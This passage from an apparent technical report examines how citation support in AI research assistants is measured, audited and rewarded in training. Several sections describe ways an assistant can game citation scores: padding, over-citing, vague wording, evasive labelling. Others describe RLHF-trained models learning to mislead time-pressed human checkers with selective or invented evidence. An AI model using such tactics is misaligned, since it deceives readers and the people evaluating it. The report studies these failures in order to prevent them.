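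The evidence that an aid helps people make decisions is strongest for relevant sources and retrieved passages. The display by Kambhamettu and colleagues is promising for people willing to spend ten minutes on a claim. Explanations help when the AI is right and do harm when it is wrong, and they raise people's confidence in both cases. Citations raised trust in the studies by Ding and colleagues and by Li and Aral, but those studies can't show whether people made better decisions. Neither can He and Liu's comparison of four displays. Ref Verifier has not yet been shown to help reviewers catch errors.

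Much of this evidence comes from small samples. In Si's experiment, each group made only about 70 judgments on claims where GPT-3.5 was wrong. The 19-point difference between passages and explanations has a margin of error of roughly 17 points, so the true effect could be very small or nearly twice as large. Kim and colleagues had far more participants but used only 12 questions, chosen because people tend to get them wrong.

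GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o wrote the explanations in these two experiments. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but if their remaining mistakes come with more coherent explanations, people may find them harder to catch than these results suggest. Both experiments also used single claims or questions with two possible answers. A reader of a long report has to decide which of its many claims to doubt before any of these aids can help.

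## Measuring how verifiable an assistant's output is

Experiments with readers are slow and expensive, so developers who want to compare two assistants usually have a language model check the citations and compute a score. That score depends on many small decisions about how the check works. Two 2026 audits of the same Google product measured the share of supported claims as 89% and 57%, and much of the gap may come from differences in these decisions.

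### From a report to a score

The evaluator first splits the report into sentences or single claims. "Northgate, a software company, moved to a four-day week and output rose by 6%" contains three claims. If one is wrong, an evaluator who counts sentences fails the whole sentence, while one who counts claims passes the other two. Splitting can also lose facts. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, had a model split 100 of Google's AI summaries into claims, and two people checked the result. Only 24 of the 1,379 extracted claims were faulty, but the model had missed 273 facts, about one in six.

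The evaluator then pairs each claim with its citations. This is easy when a citation directly follows the claim, but a single citation at the end of a paragraph could cover the last sentence or all of them. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that the citation attached to a claim was the most common source of support, but many other claims were supported only by a page cited elsewhere in the answer or by a search result the answer never cited. An evaluator who checks only the attached citation will mark these claims as unsupported, which seems fair because a reader who follows the link won't find the evidence either.

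Next, software fetches the cited pages. Some block automated visitors, and others have changed since the assistant read them. Hirsch and colleagues avoid both problems by using the page text saved in the agent's log. This is the right text for checking whether the agent read carefully, but a reader who opens the page now may see something different.

A judge, usually another language model, then compares each claim with its source and decides whether the source supports it. The last step is to count the supported claims.

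### Precision, coverage and F1

Evaluators commonly report two scores and a combination of them:

*citation precision = citations that support at least one claim they are attached to ÷ all citations*

*citation coverage = sentences whose claims all have support in the cited sources ÷ sentences that need a source*

*F1 = 2 × precision × coverage ÷ (precision + coverage)*

Suppose ten sentences in a report need a source, and the cited sources fully support six of them. Coverage, which many papers call "citation recall", is then 60%. If nine of the report's twelve citations support something, precision is 75%. F1 is 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 ÷ 1.35, or 0.67.

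F1 stays low if either precision or coverage is low. If ten sentences in a report need a source and its only citation correctly supports one of them, precision is 100% and coverage is 10%. The ordinary average of the two is 55%, but F1 is 18%.

Papers differ on whether they count partial support, which can change the result more than the choice of model does. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) checked 4,649 citations to real papers in three open models' answers to biomedical research questions. The cited paper fully supported the claim in 37% of cases, partly supported it in 47%, and was the wrong paper in 16%. Counting partial support therefore raises precision from 37% to 84%. A second AI judge put the share of wrong papers at 11%.

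The definition above counts partial support, as does the benchmark examined in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026). That benchmark also gives up to half credit when the judge can see only a source's title. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) describes a way to train research agents in which the judge is instructed to pass a citation if the source supports "some key points" of the statement.

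### Raising a score without helping the reader

Suppose the developer of the ten-sentence report adds ten more sentences, each copied from a source and correctly cited. Coverage rises to 16 out of 20 (80%), precision rises to 19 out of 22 (86%), and F1 rises from 0.67 to 0.83. But the report still has the same four sentences without full support, and the reader has twice as many sentences to read.

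Precision also rises if the assistant cites only its safest claims, or if it cites long documents, which are likely to contain some support for a claim. A link to a 300-page report counts as much as a link to the right paragraph, though the report takes far longer to check.

Adding citations to a sentence never lowers coverage, and it lowers precision only if the extra pages support nothing, so an assistant can cite five pages where one would do. Vague wording also makes it easier to score well. Almost any page on the subject would support "Some companies have reported changes in output", whereas "Output rose by 6% at Northgate" needs a page that reports that figure.

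An assistant can also benefit from *DEEPRUBRIC*'s instructions on which sentences need a source, because they exempt a summary that follows cited claims. If the assistant presented "A four-day week therefore raises output in office work" as a summary of the two trials, the judge might not check it, although it is the least supported sentence in the answer.

Neither score measures whether the assistant cited the evidence that matters most. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) therefore reports two figures for a small model. The first, the share of cited claims that their sources support, rose from 45% to 58% when the model was given more of each source it had retrieved. The second also accounts for how much of the relevant evidence the model cited. It stayed near 0.22 because the search had missed much of that evidence, a problem that the first figure alone would not have revealed.

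### Audits of research agents

*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) summarises a 2025 study in which 50–90% of the responses from seven models were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support. The share for whole responses is higher partly because a response with even one unsupported statement is not fully supported. If each statement independently had a 5% chance of lacking support, 64% of responses with 20 statements would contain at least one unsupported statement.

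The most detailed audit of newer agents is *Cited but Not Verified*, which a team at PwC published in May 2026. The team gave 14 models research questions from a pool of 130 and checked whether every citation had a working link, led to a relevant page and supported the claim. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant, but the share of claims their sources supported ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. The three open models mostly did worse and often failed to produce a cited report.

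The team also varied how many tool calls, such as searches, two of the models could make. The table shows the share of claims that the cited pages supported.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 100 | 37% | 59% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

The link and relevance scores stayed above 92% throughout. The team suggests that the models were overloaded with information and mixed up facts from different pages. That is plausible, but an agent that searches more may also write a longer report with harder claims. The paper doesn't report how many citations each percentage is based on. There may have been very few after two tool calls, so the 80% for Claude Opus 4.6 could be quite imprecise. GPT-5.4's sudden fall between 100 and 150 calls should also be replicated before anyone relies on it.

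Three features of the method probably make the support figures too low. First, when a passage has one citation at the end, the software applies it to every earlier sentence in the passage that has no citation. If a paragraph introduces the four-day week, describes Northgate, mentions Ford and then gives the 6% with a link to the Northgate report, the software would test all four sentences against that report and might fail two or three. A model that cites once per paragraph would score worse than one that cites after every sentence, even if both used their sources equally accurately.

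The judge also had to fail any claim it was uncertain about, so the failures combine contradictions, missing facts and doubtful cases. For the relevance test, the judge saw only the first 5,000 characters of each page, roughly two printed pages. The paper doesn't say whether the support test had the same limit. If it did, the judge could not have seen evidence on page 12 of a PDF.

These problems probably don't explain the whole gap between relevance and support, but they make the figures a poor estimate of how often any particular model misreports its sources.

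The CompareDR benchmark by Wu and colleagues scored assistants using models from late 2026 on evidence, which covers the quality of sources as well as support for claims. ChatGPT Deep Research with GPT-6 scored 86 out of 100, Claude Research with Claude Opus 5 scored 70, and Gemini Deep Research with Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 46. Each score averages ratings against task-specific criteria with comparisons between reports, so it isn't the percentage of claims that had support, and it depends partly on which other systems took part. When people compared 80 pairs of reports, the benchmark's automated evaluator matched their verdict on evidence only 59% of the time, its lowest agreement on any of the five qualities it judged.

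### Two audits of Google's AI Overviews

Xu and colleagues collected 7,583 AI Overviews in March and April 2026 by searching Google for trending queries. They checked 98,020 claims and found that 11.0% lacked proper support. No cited page mentioned 7.0% of the claims, a cited page contradicted 2.7%, and the cited pages disagreed with each other about 1.4%. Only 42% of the Overviews had support for every claim.

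Some of these failures come from the method. The software didn't read social media or video pages. If those pages supported every unsupported claim in the Overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. The judge also marked many weather claims as wrong that were probably right, because Google had shown live temperatures and the cited page had often changed by the time the software fetched it.

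The second audit, *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), is much less favourable. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues sent Google 3,611 health questions in September 2026 and found support for only 47.1% of the cited statements they could check. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor about a child who had bumped their head. The Overview told the parent to keep the child awake, an instruction that none of the cited pages gave.

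The judge in this audit was HallOumi, a small model built to check claims against documents. When people checked 100 of its verdicts, it turned out to be too strict. They found support for 67 statements, and HallOumi had accepted 51 of those (76.1%). It had also accepted 3 of the 33 statements without support (9.1%). With these two error rates, one can correct the measured share:

*true share = (measured share − share of bad statements accepted) ÷ (share of good statements accepted − share of bad statements accepted)*

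This gives (47.1 − 9.1) ÷ (76.1 − 9.1), or 56.7%, the corrected figure Agnoli and colleagues report. The margin of error is wide, from 45% to 69%, because the figure depends on only 100 hand-checked statements.

Even the corrected figure covers only statements with a citation, and another 4,996 factual statements had none. If those count as failures, as they do in coverage, the cited pages supported only about 40% of the factual statements. This excludes 2,618 statements that the audit couldn't settle, usually because a cited page was unreadable.

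The large gap between the two audits probably reflects differences in their questions, in how they paired claims with sources, and in their judges, so neither figure is a general error rate for AI Overviews. The health questions were longer and harder than trending searches. Xu and colleagues compared each claim with every page that the Overview cited, so a claim could pass with the wrong citation or none, whereas the medical audit used only the pages attached to the statement. Agnoli and colleagues mention an earlier evaluation that used HallOumi on other questions and found support for 67% of statements, which suggests that the judge accounts for part of the gap.

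The medical audit also compared the Overviews with criteria written by doctors. Overviews with better-supported statements were no more accurate or complete, and those without any citations did about as well as the rest. Where doctors had named a specific wrong or harmful claim to avoid, 22% of the Overviews made such a claim. A support score can show whether the cited sources back up an Overview's statements, but in this audit it did not indicate whether the advice was good.

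### Finding the step where an error entered

A developer can't tell from a low score what to fix. Hirsch and colleagues measured coverage of 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit, the three systems in their study. They then traced each faulty sentence back to the model that introduced the fault.

Suppose a final report gives an 8% rise in output at Northgate, but the report it cites gives 6%. The tracing method first compares the sentence with what the model that wrote it had received. If the notes it received had 8%, it copied them correctly, so the method moves back to the model that wrote the notes. If that model had received an excerpt with the correct 6%, it introduced the error.

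At each stage, the method checks in a fixed order for four faults, each of which needs a different repair. The model may have written something that its material doesn't support, relied on material without a citation, left out the citation altogether, or given only some of the citations needed.

Counting all of a model's errors can rank models differently than counting only the errors that reach the reader. In AI-Q, the model that writes the research notes made mistakes in 71% of its sentences, compared with 31% for the model that assembles the reports. But the assembling model caused 85% of the errors in the final reports, and the note-writing model only 15%. A developer who looked only at the error rates would have started by fixing the note-writing model, even though the assembling model caused most of the errors that readers see.

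Hirsch and colleagues tested two fixes to AI-Q on 50 questions. One replaced the research notes with excerpts from single pages, which had been the most reliable material in the system. This raised coverage from 64.5% to 69.7% and precision from 87.6% to 94.1%. The other told the final model not to use information without a citation, and raised coverage by about as much. Neither affected the overall quality of the reports. The standard errors for coverage are 3 to 4 points, so the 5-point gain could be partly due to chance.

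The tracing depends on an AI judge at every stage. When people checked which passages the judge had traced a sentence to, they agreed with it in 75% of cases. In a long chain, the judge has several chances to attribute an error to the wrong model, so the method is more useful for finding patterns across hundreds of errors than for explaining a single one.

### How well AI judges agree with people

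A judge can accept a bad citation or reject a good one, and a single agreement rate doesn't distinguish between these mistakes. If 90% of claims have support, a judge that accepts every claim agrees with people 90% of the time but catches none of the unsupported claims.

Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, which, like *Cited but Not Verified*, comes from PwC. They took a long report on 25 topics and put errors into about 60% of its claims, for example by calling a Taylor series a finite sum when it is an infinite one. Six models then proposed a verdict on each of 624 claim-citation pairs, and a person reviewed every verdict. They tested eight models as judges.

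The judges caught most of the planted errors, including about 86% of the subtlest and nearly all of the plain negations. They did much worse on good citations, wrongly rejecting between 18% and 47% of them. Price did not predict quality, even though the most expensive judge cost 49 times as much as the cheapest.

Two judges with similar F1 scores can rate the same assistant very differently. F1 combines the share of a judge's approvals that are right with the share of good citations it approves. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.67 and GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.65, but GPT-5.4-mini rejected 18% of good citations and GPT-OSS-120B rejected 47%. Their F1 scores imply that they accepted about 14% and 2% of bad citations, respectively. If 80% of an assistant's citations were good, GPT-5.4-mini would approve about 68% of all its citations and GPT-OSS-120B about 43%. That 25-point gap is about two-thirds as large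 as the one between the best and worst commercial models in *Cited but Not Verified*. The test used only one report, with far more bad citations than usual, so these error rates may not hold elsewhere.

Other judges are too lenient. In the study by Hwang and colleagues, when the judge and the human experts disagreed, the judge was usually more generous. Some disagreements are about how strict to be. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that a human annotator had accepted, apparently because it applied the rule against overstatement more strictly.

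Judges seem to agree with people more often when there is less to read. The last row of the table comes from *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether AI answers matched the findings of published medical reviews.

| Study | What the judge compared | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| *Verifiable by Construction* | A clinical claim and a short quotation | 89–91% |
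| Agnoli and colleagues | A medical statement and its cited pages | 81% |
| Hirsch and colleagues | A sentence and everything the model had received | 76% |
| Hwang and colleagues | A scientific claim and excerpts from its sources | 69% for coverage, 75% for precision |
| Jung and colleagues | A medical claim and a full review | 70% |

The studies used different labels and samples, so the pattern is only suggestive, and there are exceptions. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026) reports close agreement between its judge and a legal expert on Chinese legal research, with a kappa of 0.82, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge in the audit by Xu and colleagues agreed with people on 98 of 100 verdicts, but those people worked from the references the judge had already matched to each claim, which may have made agreement easier.

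The two experts in the study by Jung and colleagues agreed with each other on only 69% of claims, about as often as the judge agreed with each of them. A better judge might therefore not raise the agreement rate, and the evaluators would need clearer rules about what counts as support.

A developer who relies on a judge should have people label a couple of hundred claims from the assistant's own reports, including some that the judge accepted and some that it rejected. The developer can use these labels to estimate both of the judge's error rates and correct the score, as in the medical audit. When comparing two versions of an assistant, the developer should keep the judge and its instructions the same, because otherwise a change in the judge could be mistaken for an improvement in the assistant.

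### Tests of what a reader needs

Even with a perfect judge, citation scores would miss much of what makes a report checkable. They give an error in the main conclusion the same weight as one in the background. Every sentence can also pass while the conclusion overstates the evidence, which is why Singha Roy and colleagues built SmoothScore. Worledge and colleagues measured how long readers need to check a claim, but none of these audits did. The three further tests proposed here could fill some of these gaps. The numbers in them are invented.

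**Are the status labels right?** To test the labels recommended earlier for claims an assistant calculated, inferred or recalled, a developer can write questions for which the right status is known. One answer might be stated on a page, another might require a calculation from a table, and a third might appear only on pages the developer has blocked, so the assistant must recall it or admit that it found nothing. The developer should score each status separately. If 80 of 100 claims are stated and 20 are inferred, an assistant that labels all of them "stated" is right 80% of the time but mislabels every inference. The worst mistake is to label an inferred or recalled claim as stated, because the reader will then see no reason to question it.

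A developer could test whether an assistant's "uncheckable" flags are right by having a librarian spend 15 minutes trying to check each claim in a sample, without seeing the flags. Suppose the librarian can't check 10 of 100 claims, and the assistant flagged 12, including 8 of those 10. The assistant missed two uncheckable claims and discouraged the reader from checking four checkable ones. Claims that something doesn't exist need a different test. The developer can run a question about hospital trials twice, once with a trial hidden among the documents and once without it. If the assistant says "I found no trial" in the first run, its search was weak. If it says "No trial exists" in the second, it is claiming more than its search could establish.

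**Can readers find the errors in the time they have?** This test comes closest to measuring what verifiability is for. Readers get a report with 40 claims, four of them wrong, and 15 minutes to mark any they wouldn't rely on. Half of the readers, chosen at random, get a version with the feature being tested, such as previews of the supporting passages. The developer counts the errors readers find, the correct claims they reject, and how long they take. If the developer counted only the errors found, a design that made readers suspicious of everything would score well.

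The errors should come from the assistant's own drafts where possible. AI judges caught nearly all of the cruder errors that Leung and colleagues planted, and people might also find such errors unusually easy to catch. The readers should resemble the people who will use the assistant, since specialists notice different things from general readers. Asking people to look for errors makes them more careful than usual, so a second group should use the report for an ordinary task, such as advising a company on a four-day week. The developer should then count how many of the errors end up in their advice.

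If 30% of readers find a given error without the feature and 45% find it with the feature, an experiment needs about 160 readers per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Putting several errors in each report would reduce that number somewhat, but careful readers tend to find more than one, so four errors don't provide four times as much information.

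## Training assistants to produce checkable claims

Developers can use a citation score to train a model as well as to test it. The score's weaknesses then matter more, because training tends to reinforce whatever raises the score, whether or not it helps the reader.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) asks models not to mislead users, to be open about their knowledge, confidence and actions, and to express uncertainty when they reach the limits of what they know. It ranks outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. By this ranking, an assistant that hedges everything does worse than one that hedges only the answers likely to be wrong.

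In August 2026, OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes*. This matters in research because people often ask why something happened when it didn't. If a user asks why output rose in every trial of a four-day week, the assistant should first point out that output fell in the Ashby trial.

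In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to be truthful, calibrated and open about its reasoning. It also asks Claude to be honest, as a good professional would be, about what it did and didn't do, how confident it is, and any mistakes it made. An assistant that follows these standards can't imply that it read a paper when it saw only a search excerpt.

Neither document specifies which claims need a source, how precise a citation has to be, or whether assistants should distinguish calculated claims from recalled ones. An assistant could follow both and still cite a 300-page report without a page number. The 2025 Spec also made expressing uncertainty a guideline, the lowest of five levels of authority, so a company building a product on the model could turn this behavior off.

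Written rules are also only targets, as OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) measured how well OpenAI's models follow the Spec and found compliance of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking. These figures cover the whole Spec, so they give little indication of how often a model breaks the rules on honesty.

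### From human raters to automatic rewards

In *supervised fine-tuning*, developers train a model on example answers so that it becomes more likely to produce similar ones. The model learns the examples' flaws as well as their strengths.

In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own answers, and a person, a program or another model gives each one a score, called a reward. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, whatever the reason for the high score.

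The first well-known systems of this kind relied on human raters. For WebGPT (2021), OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 to search the web, collect quotations and write an answer from them. Raters compared pairs of answers alongside their quotations, and their preferences supplied the reward. DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) also gave a quotation as evidence for each answer. Raters found its answers plausible and supported for 80% of a set of factual questions, and for 90% of those it answered when it could decline the third it was least sure about. DeepMind's researchers warned that a claim can have supporting evidence and still be false.

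A rater's preference for one answer over another combines several judgments, such as whether the answer is correct, whether the quotation supports it, and how well it reads. Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) note in *MedAgent-R1* that neither system rewarded faithfulness to the evidence separately from the quality of the answer.

Most newer methods replace human raters with models, which are much cheaper. The three described next have the model being trained attempt each question eight times, then reinforce the attempts that score above the average for that question.

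### Rewarding a chain of evidence

An agent can find the right answer by a shortcut. Suppose a question asks which university the founder of a software company attended, and the only clue to the company is that it moved 80 employees to a four-day week. An agent might guess a famous university and be right. If the reward depends only on the answer, training reinforces the guess.

Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, developed a reward called CaRR to prevent this. Before training, a language model splits each question into single-step requirements. The example has three:

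1. The company moved 80 employees to a four-day week.
2. The person founded the company.
3. The person attended the university.

A judge model then checks whether the agent's answer names the company, the person and the university, and whether the cited pages support each requirement. Finally, software checks whether each supported requirement connects to the answer through other supported ones. Suppose the agent has evidence for the first and third requirements but not that this person founded this company. The first requirement then doesn't connect to the university, so the agent gets credit for only one of the three.

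Only attempts with a correct final answer earn this credit:

*reward = 0.7 × correct + 0.3 × correct × (share of requirements met ÷ best share among the eight attempts)*

Here *correct* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the best attempt meets eight of ten requirements and another correct attempt meets four, the best one scores 1.0 and the other scores 0.85.

Zhang and colleagues compared CaRR with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers, starting both times from models that had already learned by imitation. They tested the agents on BrowseComp, a set of questions about facts that are hard to find online, and allowed them twice as much text as in training. The larger model answered 20.5% of the questions correctly before reinforcement learning, 18.9% after training with rewards for correct answers alone, and 24.8% after training with CaRR. For the smaller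 model, the figures were 14.1%, 14.7% and 17.5%.

Training with CaRR improved the evidence only modestly, and even the best version documented only about half the requirements behind its correct answers. The comparison used a set of questions that all three versions of the larger model had solved, with about ten requirements per question. The agents gave connected, cited evidence for an average of 4.5 requirements before reinforcement learning, 4.0 after training on answers alone and 5.2 after training with CaRR.

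Without the check for connections, agents learned to collect people and companies that met individual requirements but had nothing to do with the answer, and the smaller model's accuracy fell from 17.5% to 15.1%. Zhang and colleagues also had to limit the judge to 20 cited pages so that agents couldn't earn credit by citing everything.

CaRR doesn't teach an agent to put each citation next to the claim it supports. The judge compares each requirement with all the cited pages together, so an agent can get full credit by listing its links at the end. An agent also gets no credit for reporting that it found the company but not the founder, although a reader would want to know this. CaRR gives no credit to wrong answers because when Zhang and colleagues tried doing so, training reinforced some of them and accuracy fell to 13.3%. The method also relies on artificial questions that split into clear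 steps, which most research questions don't.

### When a citation score is part of a larger reward

*DEEPRUBRIC* deals with full reports. Half of its reward is for content, which a judge model scores against criteria derived from documents. Citations count for 20%, the format of the output for another 20%, and searching for 10%. The citation part is itself a combination:

*citation reward = 0.6 × F1 + 0.4 × citation format*

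The format score is highest when citations point to pages the agent retrieved, are attached to more than a few words, are spread through the answer, and refer to at least six different sources. The last condition rewards citing six sources even when the question needs only one.

A report can earn a citation reward of 0.80 even if none of its claims is fully supported. The reward depends partly on F1, which is the average of the scores for individual claims. A fully supported claim scores 1. A partially supported claim gets 0.5 for support and 1 for the relevance of its source, which gives an F1 of 0.67. If every claim scores 0.67 and the format is perfect, the reward is 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4 × 1, or 0.80.

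The judge is instructed to label a claim partly supported if more than half of it matches the source and a small part is missing from the source or contradicts it. The Northgate trial lasted six months, so the claim "Output per employee rose by 6% over nine months at Northgate" would probably get this label. A whole report of such sentences would lose only 0.2 of the citation reward, which is 0.04 of the total. The agent could make up that loss by gaining three of the 28 points for content (seven equally weighted criteria, each scored out of 4).

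Padding raises this score too, and even transitions will do, because a sentence that needs no citation scores 1.

On a benchmark of questions about scientific literature, citation precision rose from 53.7% for the original model with search to 83.9% after imitation and 91.5% after reinforcement learning. Coverage rose from 40.3% to 61.4% and then 72.2%. Most of the gain in both came from imitating 200 examples written with GPT-5.1. That training took about 3 GPU-hours, compared with 750 for the reinforcement learning. The experiments varied the content criteria but not the citation reward, so they can't show how much of the gain from reinforcement learning came from rewarding citations.

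Good citation scores also don't guarantee sound conclusions. *DEEPRUBRIC* adapted its citation reward from DR Tulu, an agent with 88.6% precision and 73.7% coverage on the same benchmark. But in the tests by Singha Roy and colleagues, DR Tulu materially overstated 59–69% of its main conclusions. These tests used different questions from the benchmark, but one would expect this contrast from a reward that checks each claim separately without comparing the conclusion with all the evidence.

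### Withholding the reward when a claim lacks support

Chen and colleagues gave credit for an answer only if it was supported. They worked on medical questions, where a right answer with a wrong justification can do harm. In their example, an agent recommends the right heart drug but claims that the drug reduced certain events by 38%, when the cited trial found a 14% reduction. A doctor who believes the larger figure may monitor the patient less closely.

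One agent searches guidelines, a medical database and research abstracts, then writes a list of cited claims and an answer. During training, a small checking model estimates how likely it is that each claim follows from the evidence it cites. If every claim scores above 0.7, the agent gets 1 point for a correct answer plus half the claims' average score. If any claim falls short or has no citation, the agent gets nothing for the answer and loses 0.25 points. Smaller rewards and penalties encourage relevant searches and discourage excessive ones.

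A correct answer whose claims score 0.9 on average therefore earns 1.45 points before the smaller terms, and the same answer with one unsupported claim earns −0.25. The agent can't make up for a bad claim by adding good ones, as it could if the reward were just an average of the claim scores.

| Training | Correct answers | Claims without support |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 69.6% | 16.5% |
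| Plus reward for correct answers and good searching | 74.8% | 28.5% |
| Plus reward for correct answers only | 74.6% | 31.8% |
| Full reward, but answers count even if a claim lacks support | 75.0% | 12.8% |
| Full reward | 75.1% | 4.7% |

Training on correct answers alone made the model more accurate but nearly doubled its share of unsupported claims. An average quality score would have hidden the increase in unsupported claims, because the average over five qualities rose from 3.42 to 3.65 on a scale from 0 to 5, while the score for factual support fell from 3.25 to 2.82.

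Chen and colleagues also tested whether the agents used their evidence by replacing it with passages retrieved for other questions. Accuracy fell by about 17 points for the agent trained with the full reward, but only about 5 for the agent trained on answers alone. The second agent must therefore have been answering largely from memory. These drops are approximate because the scores with normal evidence seem to come from a larger set of questions.

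The fully trained agent doesn't seem to have passed the checking model's tests by writing vaguely. It named 2.3 specific medical terms per sentence, compared with 2.1 for the agent trained on answers alone. The results in the table come from a different judge, GPT-5.5, so they don't just show that the agent learned to pass its own checker's tests. Two doctors agreed with GPT-5.5 on 91% of a sample of 300 claims.

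The main experiments used a model with seven billion parameters, far smaller than those behind commercial assistants, though the method also worked on one twice that size. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the reward can't detect a missing caveat. If a trial found that a drug helps only patients under 60, an agent could leave out the age limit and still pass, provided the checking model accepted the broader claim.

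### Why rewarding correct answers doesn't improve citations

Khan and Bhuyan used their planted-words test to check whether answer-based training makes citations more faithful. They gave the same questions and passages to three search agents (Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search) and to the model all three were built from, then compared how often the citations followed the planted words.

None of the agents did detectably better than the original model. Search-R1 and ReSearch ranged from 1.6 points better to 4.3 points worse, differences that could all be due to chance. R-Search was slightly worse on all four datasets, but the difference was statistically significant on only one, where the rate rose from 2.9% to 5.9%. The experiment could reliably detect only changes of about seven points or more, so it could have missed a small benefit.

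The reward explains the result, because all three agents were rewarded for a final answer that matched a reference answer. R-Search also earned credit for steps in its search. Suppose eight attempts all answer "Heath Ledger", but four cite the article about him and four cite the plot of a Batman cartoon. All eight earn the same reward for the answer, so training does not favor the four that cite the article.

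Chen and colleagues found that answer-based training made citations worse, whereas Khan and Bhuyan found little change. The two results are compatible. Chen and colleagues let their agent choose its own evidence and measured whether the evidence it cited supported each claim. Khan and Bhuyan fixed the evidence and measured which passage an agent cited, so their test would not have detected whether the agent had learned to search carelessly. Chen and colleagues also tested Search-R1 and found that 25.2% of its claims lacked support, compared with 17.7% for the original model with ordinary retrieval. Some of that gap may be because Search-R1 had not been trained on the medical questions used in the test.

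Models get better at choosing sources when the reward depends on the source. Choi and colleagues rewarded a small model only when it found the paper that a scientific passage had originally cited. Training on 350 passages raised its success rate on new passages from 49.4% to 59.8%. The reward didn't depend on whether the paper supported the passage, so an assistant trained this way would still need a check that its sources support its claims.

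Khan and Bhuyan suggest using their test as a training penalty, so that a model loses reward whenever its citation follows the planted words. This would take few resources because it needs no judge. But they always planted the words at the end of a passage, so a model could learn to ignore the ends of passages. Varying the position would make this harder.

### Training that makes answers look checked

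The worst outcome would be an assistant that learns to make its claims look well supported when they aren't. Experimental evidence suggests this can happen unintentionally. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models to answer questions about long texts and complete programming tasks, using rewards meant to reflect human approval. People with only a few minutes per item then judged whether the answers were right.

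Training made people more likely to approve the answers but didn't make the answers more correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs. The trained models had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and consistent but false arguments. Some of their programs passed the simple tests people wrote but failed on other inputs.

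The models were small and are now old, and the time limit made checking harder. But readers of AI reports are also short of time, and most check less than these participants did. String matching would catch invented quotations, but an assistant trained on readers' ratings could learn to choose real quotations that support the wrong answer.

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tried to train a model to write solutions that are easier to check. A strong model, the prover, solved school-level maths problems, and a much weaker one, the verifier, judged whether each solution was right. The prover earned reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. The researchers then trained the verifier on both kinds of solution and repeated the process.

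Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful solutions became easier to follow. People checking under time pressure also became more accurate at judging the helpful solutions, although none of them had taken part in the training. However, the helpful prover gained only about half as much accuracy as a model trained purely to be correct. People also became worse at judging the sneaky solutions, so a developer using this method would have to keep the sneaky role from reaching users.

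The rewards for research agents lack the sneaky role. CaRR, DEEPRUBRIC and MedAgent-R1 all use a judge that doesn't change during training, so an agent that finds a weakness in it can keep exploiting it. A sneaky research agent could write reports with false claims and real citations, and the judge could learn from the false claims it missed. This is harder than in maths because research questions seldom have an answer key. The developer could start with expert-checked reports and have the sneaky agent change a few facts.

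*RLAC* (2025), by Mian Wu and colleagues, describes a related method for longer texts. A critic model learns to point out the most likely error in each text, and an outside check decides whether the critic is right. The critic earns a reward if it is right, and otherwise the model that wrote the text does. This avoids checking every claim, but it requires an outside check that is hard to fool.

### A proposed reward for labels and flags

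Readers need labels that show how the assistant got a claim and flags on claims they can't check, but none of these rewards covers either. The following reward is an untested proposal, and its weights are illustrative.

*reward = answer × gate + 0.3 × labels + 0.2 × flags*

*Answer* is the share of required points that the report gets right. Some training questions should have no answer in the available documents. For these, the right response is to report what the assistant searched and that it found nothing. *Gate* is 1 if every claim labelled "stated" has full support in its cited passage and 0 otherwise, as in MedAgent-R1.

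*Labels* is the share of claims that the assistant labels with the correct status, calculated separately for each status and then averaged. If a report contains claims of two statuses, an assistant that gives them all the same label scores at most 0.5. *Flags* is the share of uncheckable claims that the assistant flags minus the share of checkable claims that it flags. An assistant that flags eight of ten uncheckable claims and four of 90 checkable ones scores 0.80 − 0.04, or 0.76. Flagging everything or nothing scores 0.

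This version has a serious flaw, because it would train the assistant to label every claim "inferred", even those that came from a source. If a report has 80 stated claims and 20 inferred ones, and each stated claim has a 1% chance of lacking full support, the chance that all 80 pass is 0.99⁸⁰, or about 45%. Leaving flags aside, an assistant that gives a correct answer and labels its claims honestly earns an average of about 0.45 + 0.30 = 0.75. If it labels everything "inferred" instead, the gate has nothing to test, and it earns 1 + 0.15 = 1.15.

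The gate should therefore cover only the few claims that decide the conclusion. It should also close if the assistant labels one of these claims "inferred" when the training documents state it. With five such claims, all stated in the documents, the honest assistant passes about 95% of the time and earns 1.25 on average, while the evasive one earns 0.15.

An assistant could still raise its score in other ways:

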